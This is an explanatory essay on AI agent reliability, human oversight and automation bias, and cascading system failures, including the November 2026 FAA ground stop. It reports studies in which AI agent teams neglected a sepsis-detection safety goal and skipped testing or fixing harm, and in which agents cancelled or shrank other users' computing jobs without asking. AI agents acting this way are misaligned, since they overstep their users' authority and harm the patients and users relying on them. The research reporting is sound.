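Time horizons reflect both skill and reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two using ideas from aviation and nuclear safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 research tasks requiring web browsing and file handling, and on 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking. Each agent tried every task five times.

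The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and asked agents how confident they were. From the results they calculated twelve measures. The measure for consistent outcomes takes the share of attempts that succeed, p, and scores each task as:

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds on all five attempts or fails all five. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

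Over two years of releases, agents' overall reliability improved only slightly, while their accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on customer service tasks and barely on research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models gave better estimates of how often they would be right, but on the research tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

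The consistency score probably makes progress look slower than it is. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0, though most users would prefer the newer model. The test also covered only two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and a different agent setup might have given different results. Still, a firm that automates refunds needs consistency. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on the customer-service tasks, though the newest models broke fewer rules.

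Later scores are better but still leave a lot of room for error. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of AA-AnalystAgent questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always got the same questions right and the others wrong, to about 91%, if every question were equally hard for it (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). Someone who asked once and got a convincing spreadsheet could not tell whether the model's errors were concentrated in certain questions or spread across all of them.

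### When steps don't compound

The pⁿ formula assumes that one wrong step ruins the whole job. Often it doesn't, because the agent notices the mistake and undoes it. If an agent errs on a share e of its steps and repairs a share d of those errors, the error rate that compounds is:

e × (1 − d)

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e) and repairs 90% of its errors (d), only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly is then 90%, compared with 37% without repair. Repairing 90% of errors helps as much as cutting the error rate to a tenth. The repair rate works like the catch rate in the loss formula, except that the agent catches its own errors.

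Agents do well at programming because a failed test reveals the mistake, and the agent can restore the old version of the file and try again. Even if each full attempt succeeds only 37% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 75% of the time, and a reliable final test can identify it. An agent can't recover this way after it has sent an email or a payment, or when its mistakes produce no visible failure.

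Checking every step can nearly eliminate errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every one correctly.

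The system asked a fresh copy of the model for each move and showed it only the current position and the strategy to follow. It threw out replies that were too long or in the wrong format, counted each remaining reply as a vote, and kept asking until one answer led by three votes. If each vote is right with probability p and the votes are independent, the chance that a wrong answer wins is at most about ((1 − p)/p)³. At p = 0.998 that is roughly 8 in a billion, which gives a 99% chance of a perfect run. Without voting, the same model would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

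The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each move has one correct answer, the position contains everything needed to find it, and the researchers already knew a strategy that always works. Most office work has none of these features, and the hardest part is often deciding what the steps should be. Voting also depends on the answers having independent errors, but repeated answers from one model often share a mistake.

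### What happens when agents work in teams

Companies often split long jobs among several agents. If five agents work in sequence and each gets its part right 95% of the time, the result is right only about 77% of the time unless one of them corrects another's mistakes.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how errors build up in teams of agents. Agents that worked separately, with nobody checking their work before it was combined, amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. With a central coordinator, the figure was 4.4. Coordination helped greatly on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but every kind of team did worse than one agent on tasks where each step depended on the last. The amplification factor compares error rates, so it doesn't mean that teams failed 17 times as many tasks.

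Teams can also fail because their members think too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running OpenAI's Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The share of requests going to the most popular option was almost the same in both cases, but agents given the same number tended to choose it together. Different numbers did not help groups running Anthropic's Haiku, whose agents chose that option in every condition.

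### Safety that nobody owns

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents is as careful as a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a project manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, usually running each setup about 30 times.

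With Claude Mythos Preview, the team of agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means it missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, in which a news recommender had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. More capable models therefore don't reliably have smaller gaps, and testing a model alone is a poor guide to how it will behave in a team.

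Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to assume that someone else will deal with a problem. Programmers with one module each were less likely to run the finished system on real data, and less likely to fix the harm when they saw it. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

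An AI model labelled the behaviour in the transcripts for that analysis. The researchers had told it how each run turned out, which may have biased its labels even though it had to quote evidence. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the recommender. The team's choices also saved money, so they count as errors only if the single agent's balance between cost and safety was the right one. That seems a reasonable assumption for sepsis, where a missed case in the scenario is fatal.

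Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. A written safety specification added 15 points on its own, apparently by making agents more cautious. Together they added 32 points. The combination worked most reliably across both tasks, and it also worked best on a set of consulting proposals, where an ethics lead replaced the safety lead. All five models were Anthropic's, so the remedies may work differently with other companies' models.

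### Agents with different users

The agents in that study shared a goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same resource. It uses 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models run in each. In every setting, a team with one agent per user did worse than a single coordinator serving everyone, even when the agents could message one another.

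The largest gap between the coordinator and the team came when researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%. Agents in larger teams also left more of the work to others. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models had the different problem of often cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without asking.

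In a fully booked clinic, each agent had to get an urgent patient seen by moving a routine appointment and rebooking the displaced patient. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams managed this for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. In 57% of the teams' failures, the agent handling the patient had every relevant fact when it last acted but still didn't make the booking. Opus 5 teams did better overall when their agents couldn't send messages.

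When AI personal assistants placed a group order, one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, often reached the agent placing the order too late. In at least 94% of the orders that went through, somebody had sent that agent the request, but the message had reached its working memory before it paid in only 47% to 67% of them.

Each failure needed a different fix. On the computing budget, a lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not the largest teams. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' results from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Neither approach helped much with group orders. Letting only a lead agent pay fixed 47% of failed Opus 5 orders, hardly more than the 46% that succeeded when the researchers reran them unchanged. Blocking payment until the agent had read its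 messages fixed 73%.

The software's designers could impose that last check without any agent's cooperation. Leads and shared instructions need someone with authority over every agent, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces won't always have such a person. For example, a clinic can control its own booking agents but may not be able to control its patients' agents.

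## Why people catch fewer errors as the machine improves

When software can't stop a mistake, companies usually rely on a person to notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation. In practice, the catch rate tends to fall as the machine improves, although the loss formula treats it as independent of the error rate. Anthropic gave this as one reason for thinking that its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest.

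### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from the machine is hard because the operator is out of practice. Someone who used to steady a process with a few smooth adjustments starts to overcorrect. The operator also knows less about what the process is currently doing. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who responds to an alarm may have to act at once. And since operators mainly have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, taking over requires more skill than normal running did.

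Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. More fundamentally, the company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, but still expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

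Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, called the general problem the "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). She argued that the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. For example, an insurance reviewer makes the first kind of error by approving an overpayment because the software recommended it, and the second by overlooking a forged receipt because no warning appeared.

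### Why a sensible reviewer stops checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model to show that even a reviewer who weighs costs correctly will check less as the AI improves, so boredom and laziness aren't the only explanations.

Suppose finding an error in a draft takes T minutes of searching on average. An error that gets through costs M minutes of work later, and one that the reviewer catches costs R minutes to repair. If an error is still there, another minute of searching has roughly a 1/T chance of finding it, which saves M − R minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth spending only while the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error is above:

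p* = T / (M − R)

If T is 5 minutes and M − R is 500 minutes, the threshold is 1%. The reviewer searches until the risk has dropped to 1% and then stops, whatever the AI's error rate was to begin with:

| AI's error rate | Checking time per draft | Catch rate | Errors let through in 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10.4 minutes | 87.5% | 100 |
| 4% | 6.9 minutes | 75% | 100 |
| 2% | 3.5 minutes | 50% | 100 |
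| 1% | none | 0% | 100 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the reviewer's catch rate falls from 75% to 0%, so the same number of errors get through. The better AI saves the reviewer seven minutes a draft but doesn't improve the finished work. Quality improves only once the error rate drops below 1%. The number of missed errors stays exactly the same because of how Lijo assumes people search, and under other assumptions it rises or falls slightly.

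This is a reasonable tradeoff if the reviewer has the numbers right. But the later harm from a mistake often falls on a customer, and a reviewer who ignores that harm will stop checking too early. Reviewers can also misjudge the AI's error rate. If they believe that it errs a tenth as often as it really does, and still do some checking, ten times as many errors get through. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a reviewer needs to carefully check about 300 drafts in a row without finding an error, whereas 20 clean drafts are compatible with a rate of nearly 14%.

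The model also assumes that a rare error is as easy to spot as a common one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Few experiments vary how good the AI is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured each applicant's maths score. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85% of the time or one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had.

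Recruiters followed the better AI about 74% of the time and the weaker one about 53%. They spent around 19 seconds on each application with the better AI and 30 with the weaker one, while recruiters working alone spent 20. Compared with working alone, then, the better AI hardly reduced effort and the weaker one increased it.

The recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time alone, 74.4% with the better AI and 75.4% with the weaker one. The one-point difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI had a clearer advantage on a second measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

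Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations. They overruled about a quarter of them, and accuracy dropped by more than ten points, so most of those changes must have been mistakes. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is sensible when every mistake does about the same harm, but less so when a few do far more harm than the rest and a person has a chance of recognising them.

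### When the machine is wrong

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how misleading AI affects people's judgement, in a study they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. They did best if they worried more about patients who were heading for an emergency than about the others.

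Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means their ratings no longer separated the two groups of patients, and a larger fall means they worried more about the wrong patients. Some of the misleading predictions were for cases that nurses handled easily on their own.

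The researchers don't think the participants were slacking. They seem not to have recognised which predictions were wrong, so telling them to try harder might not have helped. Nearly all of them were students, though, and the worst figures come from the AI's worst predictions, which would be less common on a real ward.

Language models have a similar effect, even on people who know about the danger. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. Half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no errors. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians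 Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school had 1,372 people solve reasoning puzzles, some without a chatbot and some with one that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than without it when its answers were right, and 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Participants accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, as Orland reported in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had just misled them.

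*AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) summarises an October 2026 study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgements while checking an AI's answers for wrong facts, bias and unsafe actions. They caught 36.7% of the bad answers when working alone, but only 20.6% when an AI assistant helped them check. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because the assistants made them better at recognising good answers, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the drop in errors caught.

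### Has any study found a fall from 75% to nothing?

None of these experiments found a fall that large. In the Stanford and UK study, the share of bad answers that people missed rose by about a quarter, from 63.3% to 79.4%. An AI that made 20% fewer errors would offset that rise. If its error rate fell from 4% to 1%, as in the example, missed errors would still drop from about 2.5% to 0.8% of all answers.

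If an AI's errors fall to a quarter of their previous number, weaker checking can cancel out the improvement only if reviewers were catching at least 75% of errors before. Below that rate, fewer errors would get through even if reviewers stopped catching any. Human review in many offices falls far short of 75%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 203 scientific reviewers found only about a third of ten major errors. Where people catch few mistakes, a better AI will almost certainly reduce the number that get through, as long as they don't give it more or riskier work.

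Places with excellent checking have much more to lose when checking gets worse. If operators and alarms catch 99% of errors and the rate falls to 90%, ten times as many get through, so the AI would have to make a tenth as many errors to keep the number of missed errors the same. Power stations and cockpits are closer to this case than a claims office is, but the experiments above don't test anything like it. They also mostly compare people with and without AI, not people using a good AI with people using a better one. Errors were common in the experiments, too. The doctors faced a planted error in every second case, while a reviewer who sees one error in a thousand drafts has much less reason to stay suspicious.

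### Fading skills

Reviewers can regain attention quickly, but skills take longer to rebuild. Social Europe's *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* notes that in 2013 US regulators asked airlines to schedule more manual flying because pilots' skills had faded so much under automation. It also reports that Turkish students who practised with an AI tutor that gave them answers did worse in the exam than students who had never used it. A version that gave only hints did no harm.

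The students were failing to learn something new, not forgetting a skill they already had, so this is only indirect evidence about experienced staff. It is more relevant to their successors. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models human checking skill as a reserve. Human skill adds little while an automated checker works, so a firm that considers only those periods has little reason to pay for it. When the checker fails, the firm has to rely on whatever skill its staff still have.

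### Keeping reviewers alert

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer can keep them thinking. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it also loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Explanations are less dependable. They help when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem from scratch, but in other cases they can make people trust the AI more. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that in the nursing study, notes highlighting the relevant patient data did almost nothing to counter a wrong prediction shown as a solid red bar.

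Shaw and Nave's participants were much more likely to overrule a wrong chatbot when they were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback, but faulty answers still lowered their accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar result from five experiments. Access to AI advice, which was usually wrong, almost stopped people from admitting they didn't know, and paying them for accuracy only partly restored their judgement. Most jobs can't provide immediate feedback, because nobody yet knows which answers are wrong.

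Warnings about particular answers are more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial tested the two cues together, so either one might account for most of the gain. The traffic light's reliability also depends on how accurately the three models rate each case.

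Changing the form of the advice can also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Help based on the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and did not measurably lower it where the AI was wrong. This may be because people who see two possible answers have to choose between them.

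### Planted errors

Managers can also slip deliberate mistakes into the work and see whether reviewers find them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

Suppose, in Lijo's model, that an AI's error rate is 1% and managers plant errors in another 3% of drafts. If missing a planted error is as bad for the reviewers as missing a real one, they face an error rate of 4%, so they go back to spending seven minutes on each draft and catching 75% of errors. Over 10,000 drafts, the number of real errors they miss falls from 100 to 25. But the extra checking takes about 1,150 hours, or 15 hours for each real error caught. The reviewers had assumed that the harm from a real error was equivalent to 500 minutes of work, so the extra checking is worthwhile only if the true harm is much greater.

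Bainbridge opposed artificially raising a computer's failure rate, arguing that operators would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker when staff know that managers are planting the errors, and managers may want a little distrust. A bigger difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. Reviewers may get good at spotting planted errors and still miss others, especially omissions.

### Saving review for what can't be undone

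Because attention is limited, a firm could have reviewers check only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Reviewing only those would give people 125 times as long for each one. Lijo's model supports this, because higher stakes justify more checking. If the loss from an uncaught error is equivalent to 50,000 minutes instead of 500, a reviewer facing a 1% error rate should spend 23 minutes on each action and will catch 99% of the errors.

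The case for focusing human review on irreversible actions rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Reviewers would still see mostly correct actions, so their attention may drift. Someone also has to sort the actions correctly, and harm can build up from actions that are each reversible, as it did with Robodebt's wrong debts.

Some failures also happen too fast for any reviewer to catch. Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If designers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process at all.

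Firms can also send people the cases most likely to be wrong, if the AI gives a useful signal of its own uncertainty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### AI systems that check other AI

Software doesn't tire after half an hour, and the best AI checkers now find a large share of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test on astrophysics and machine learning papers. The best reviewers found over 80% of the general errors, while two specialised reviewing models found under 3% of all errors, so the choice of checker matters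 a great deal.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information from the paper. The study also didn't count false alarms. A checker that flags everything would catch every error, but people would have as much to read as before.

Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might expect, because models make many of the same errors. An AI checker may also check less when it trusts the drafter too much. Lijo had one model check short briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When told the drafter's true error rate, the checker let no wrong figures through. When told a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This was a small experiment with one model, and a firm could avoid the problem by fixing how much the checker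 must check. But it shows that replacing a human reviewer with an AI doesn't automatically remove the effect of too much trust.

Someone still has to notice when the AI checker fails, just as someone had to notice a broken alarm in Bainbridge's plants. Planted errors work better for testing an AI checker than for supervising people, because a firm can use them every day at little cost and without hurting anyone's morale. The firm then gets a running estimate of the checker's catch rate for each kind of error that someone has thought to plant.

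## How a small fault spreads through a connected system

Even a very good checker misses some errors, and the damage they do depends on what they set off. The loss formula gives every uncaught error the same average harm, S, but in a power grid or a telephone network, the same fault can be harmless one day and stop most of the system on another.

One fault can become many in three ways. The first is repetition. If 40 hospitals install dosing software with the same wrong conversion, they all make the same mistake. Robodebt's errors multiplied this way. The second is a common cause. If all 40 keep their patient records in one data centre and its cooling fails, they lose their records together, though nothing is wrong at any hospital. The third is a cascade, in which one hospital loses power and sends its patients to the next, which fills up and turns patients away to a third.

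Each pattern needs a different remedy. Correcting the software stops a repeated error everywhere it occurs. A second data centre protects the records, provided it doesn't share the first one's power supply or cooling. In a cascade, the failures happen one after another, so spare beds at the second hospital can keep the failure from reaching the third.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A pump stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and a control room light made it look as if the valve had closed. The operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor partly melted, although each fault was fairly minor.

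Perrow thought such accidents come from interactive complexity combined with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches the next too fast for anyone to step in, because there is little spare time or capacity. A university is complex, but a mistake in the exam timetable can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but few of its parts can interact in surprising ways.

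Complexity also requires people on the spot to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a rehearsed plan immediately. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both. He also thought adding safety devices could backfire, because each device is another part that can fail or confuse the operators.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that some organisations manage both. In the 1980s they studied US Navy aircraft carriers, a nuclear power plant and the US air traffic control system, which all did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, senior officers give the orders in quiet periods. When the deck is busy, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decision, and a junior sailor can stop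 a landing. Crews train constantly, duplicate important checks and report their own mistakes.

These theories are hard to test against each other. Perrow predicted that accidents were inevitable in the long run, not that they would be frequent, so a good decade doesn't refute him. The Berkeley group chose its organisations for their good records, and others with the same habits may have had worse luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using close calls with US nuclear weapons, and found that Perrow's explained them better. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar in Greenland that it had been sent to watch as an extra safeguard.

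### The flight stoppage of 13 November 2026

A recent failure in US air traffic control is relevant to both theories. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the system, halted departures for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The trouble began during routine maintenance, as the contractor L3Harris was replacing the FAA's old copper lines with optical fibre. On 21 October one of its technicians tried and failed to install a new router, a device that directs traffic between parts of a network, at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. When he came back on 13 November, a fault he didn't know about in the main fibre line stopped the router from configuring itself properly. He "forced it through", FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how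 faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. A flood of messages then spread through the network from a backup copper line.

A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, whose equipment was about three weeks old, also began flooding the network. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, enough to make the older routers unstable. Radar and radio feeds became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

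All the growth patterns seem to have played a part. The flood passed from one remote site to the older routers and on to the control centres, which is a cascade. A second new router misbehaved in the same way, which looks like repetition. The centres' backup lines were affected along with their primary ones, apparently because both relied on the same overloaded network.

L3Harris blocked the two sites, and the network stabilised. The FAA let departures resume at 8:15 p.m. Eastern time and switched off broadcasting on about 60 similar routers. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop. The three-day total exceeded 18,000, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), partly because planes and crews were in the wrong places.

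Some radar and radio feeds kept working, and the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air when the stop began landed safely. Aircraft can wait at a gate, so holding departures caused a great many delays but gave controllers less traffic to handle on unreliable equipment. In Perrow's terms, the FAA loosened the coupling. The safe landings lend some support to the Berkeley group, but the origin of the failure fits Perrow's theory well. A damaged fibre line, a difficult installation and ageing routers are all ordinary problems, and Bedford said that together they revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design.

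Technicians had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times without trouble, but 68 successes in a row would happen about half the time even if one installation in 100 went wrong this way. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. At that rate, about 36 of the conversions would fail.

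The parties disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper division made the new router, says it worked as the installer had configured it, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames L3Harris and has asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Bedford's description of the failure as a "bad installation" is preliminary.

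These explanations could all be partly right. A badly configured router may have caused so much trouble only because the older routers couldn't handle its messages. The fact that one remote site could disturb 17 control centres matters more for preventing a repeat. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reported that the FAA adopted new safeguards for such changes after a similar router failure in November 2009, and that Bedford told Congress he doesn't think they have been effective.

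Investigators have found no sign that AI was involved. AI was an obvious possible cause because the FAA had extended SMART, an AI-powered planning tool, to all 22 centres on 10 November. But SMART only makes recommendations to people, and both the FAA and the tool's maker ruled it out as the cause, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*.

### The branching model

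Bedford told Congress that the FAA's network "breaks every day" somewhere, usually without disrupting flights. A simple model shows how a system can absorb small faults for years and then fail almost everywhere.

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, treat failures like a family tree. Each failure directly causes a random number of further failures, and the average of that number is the propagation factor, λ (lambda). One initial fault causes λ failures on average, those cause λ² more, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total, including the initial fault, is:

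1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

A disturbance that starts θ faults therefore leads to θ/(1 − λ) failures on average, though this average leaves out most of what matters. Like the paper, the table assumes that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events.

| Propagation factor (λ) | Average failures per initial fault | Faults that cause nothing further | Faults that grow to 100 or more failures | Share of all failures that come from those large cascades |
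|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | practically none | practically none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7.1% | 93% |

Even when each failure causes an average of 0.99 further failures (λ = 0.99), more than a third of faults cause none. An operator who watches a few dozen faults would struggle to tell this system from one at λ = 0.9, but the system at 0.99 has ten times as many failures in the long run, nearly all of them in a few very large cascades.

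At λ = 1, each failure causes exactly one more on average, so cascades have no tendency to shrink or grow, and how far each one goes depends on chance. For large r, the probability that a cascade reaches at least r failures falls only as 1/√r, so multiplying r by 100 makes such a cascade only ten times rarer. Distributions like this are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve.

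When λ is below 1, cascade sizes follow roughly the same curve up to a cut-off, beyond which larger cascades quickly become very rare. The cut-off is around 190 failures at λ = 0.9 and around 20,000 at λ = 0.99. When λ is above 1, cascades either stay small or spread through much of the system, a pattern that *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) also describes. At λ = 1.1, about 82% of faults still die out without spreading far.

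### Measuring propagation

Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, estimated λ for power lines from 14 years of records at a large North American utility. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade and started a new generation within it after any gap of more than a minute. Of 6,687 cascades, 84% stopped after the first generation. On average, each outage led to 0.28 more.

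The figure was 0.55 for cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 for the rest. Some of that difference arises because a storm can knock down several lines within an hour, and the method counts the later failures as consequences of the first rather than of the storm. Lines also failed in pairs at the start of 8.4% of events, though independent failures would produce such pairs in at most 0.2%. In more than half of these pairs, the lines met at one end, probably because some substations disconnect both lines when they detect certain faults.

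The average λ of 0.28 is well below 1, but it combines calm and bad conditions. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (2018) fits a curve to utility records in which a cascade of ten generations is about 1,000 times rarer than one that stops after the first. In storms, it is only about 160 times rarer. If λ stayed at 0.28, a ten-generation cascade would be more than 100,000 times rarer, so propagation seems to speed up in the few cascades that keep going.

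Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) estimated that large blackouts on the grid serving western North America carry more risk than medium ones, based on both their frequency and their size.

### How overloaded parts pass on their load

Overload is the likeliest reason for the speeding up. When a power line fails, its electricity flows through other lines, which become more likely to fail themselves. Dobson, Carreras and Newman connect this to λ with a model in which many identical parts carry random loads. A part fails when its load passes a limit, and its failure adds a small load, P, to every other part. With n parts whose loads are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, where the maximum is the limit itself:

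λ ≈ n × P / (maximum load − minimum load)

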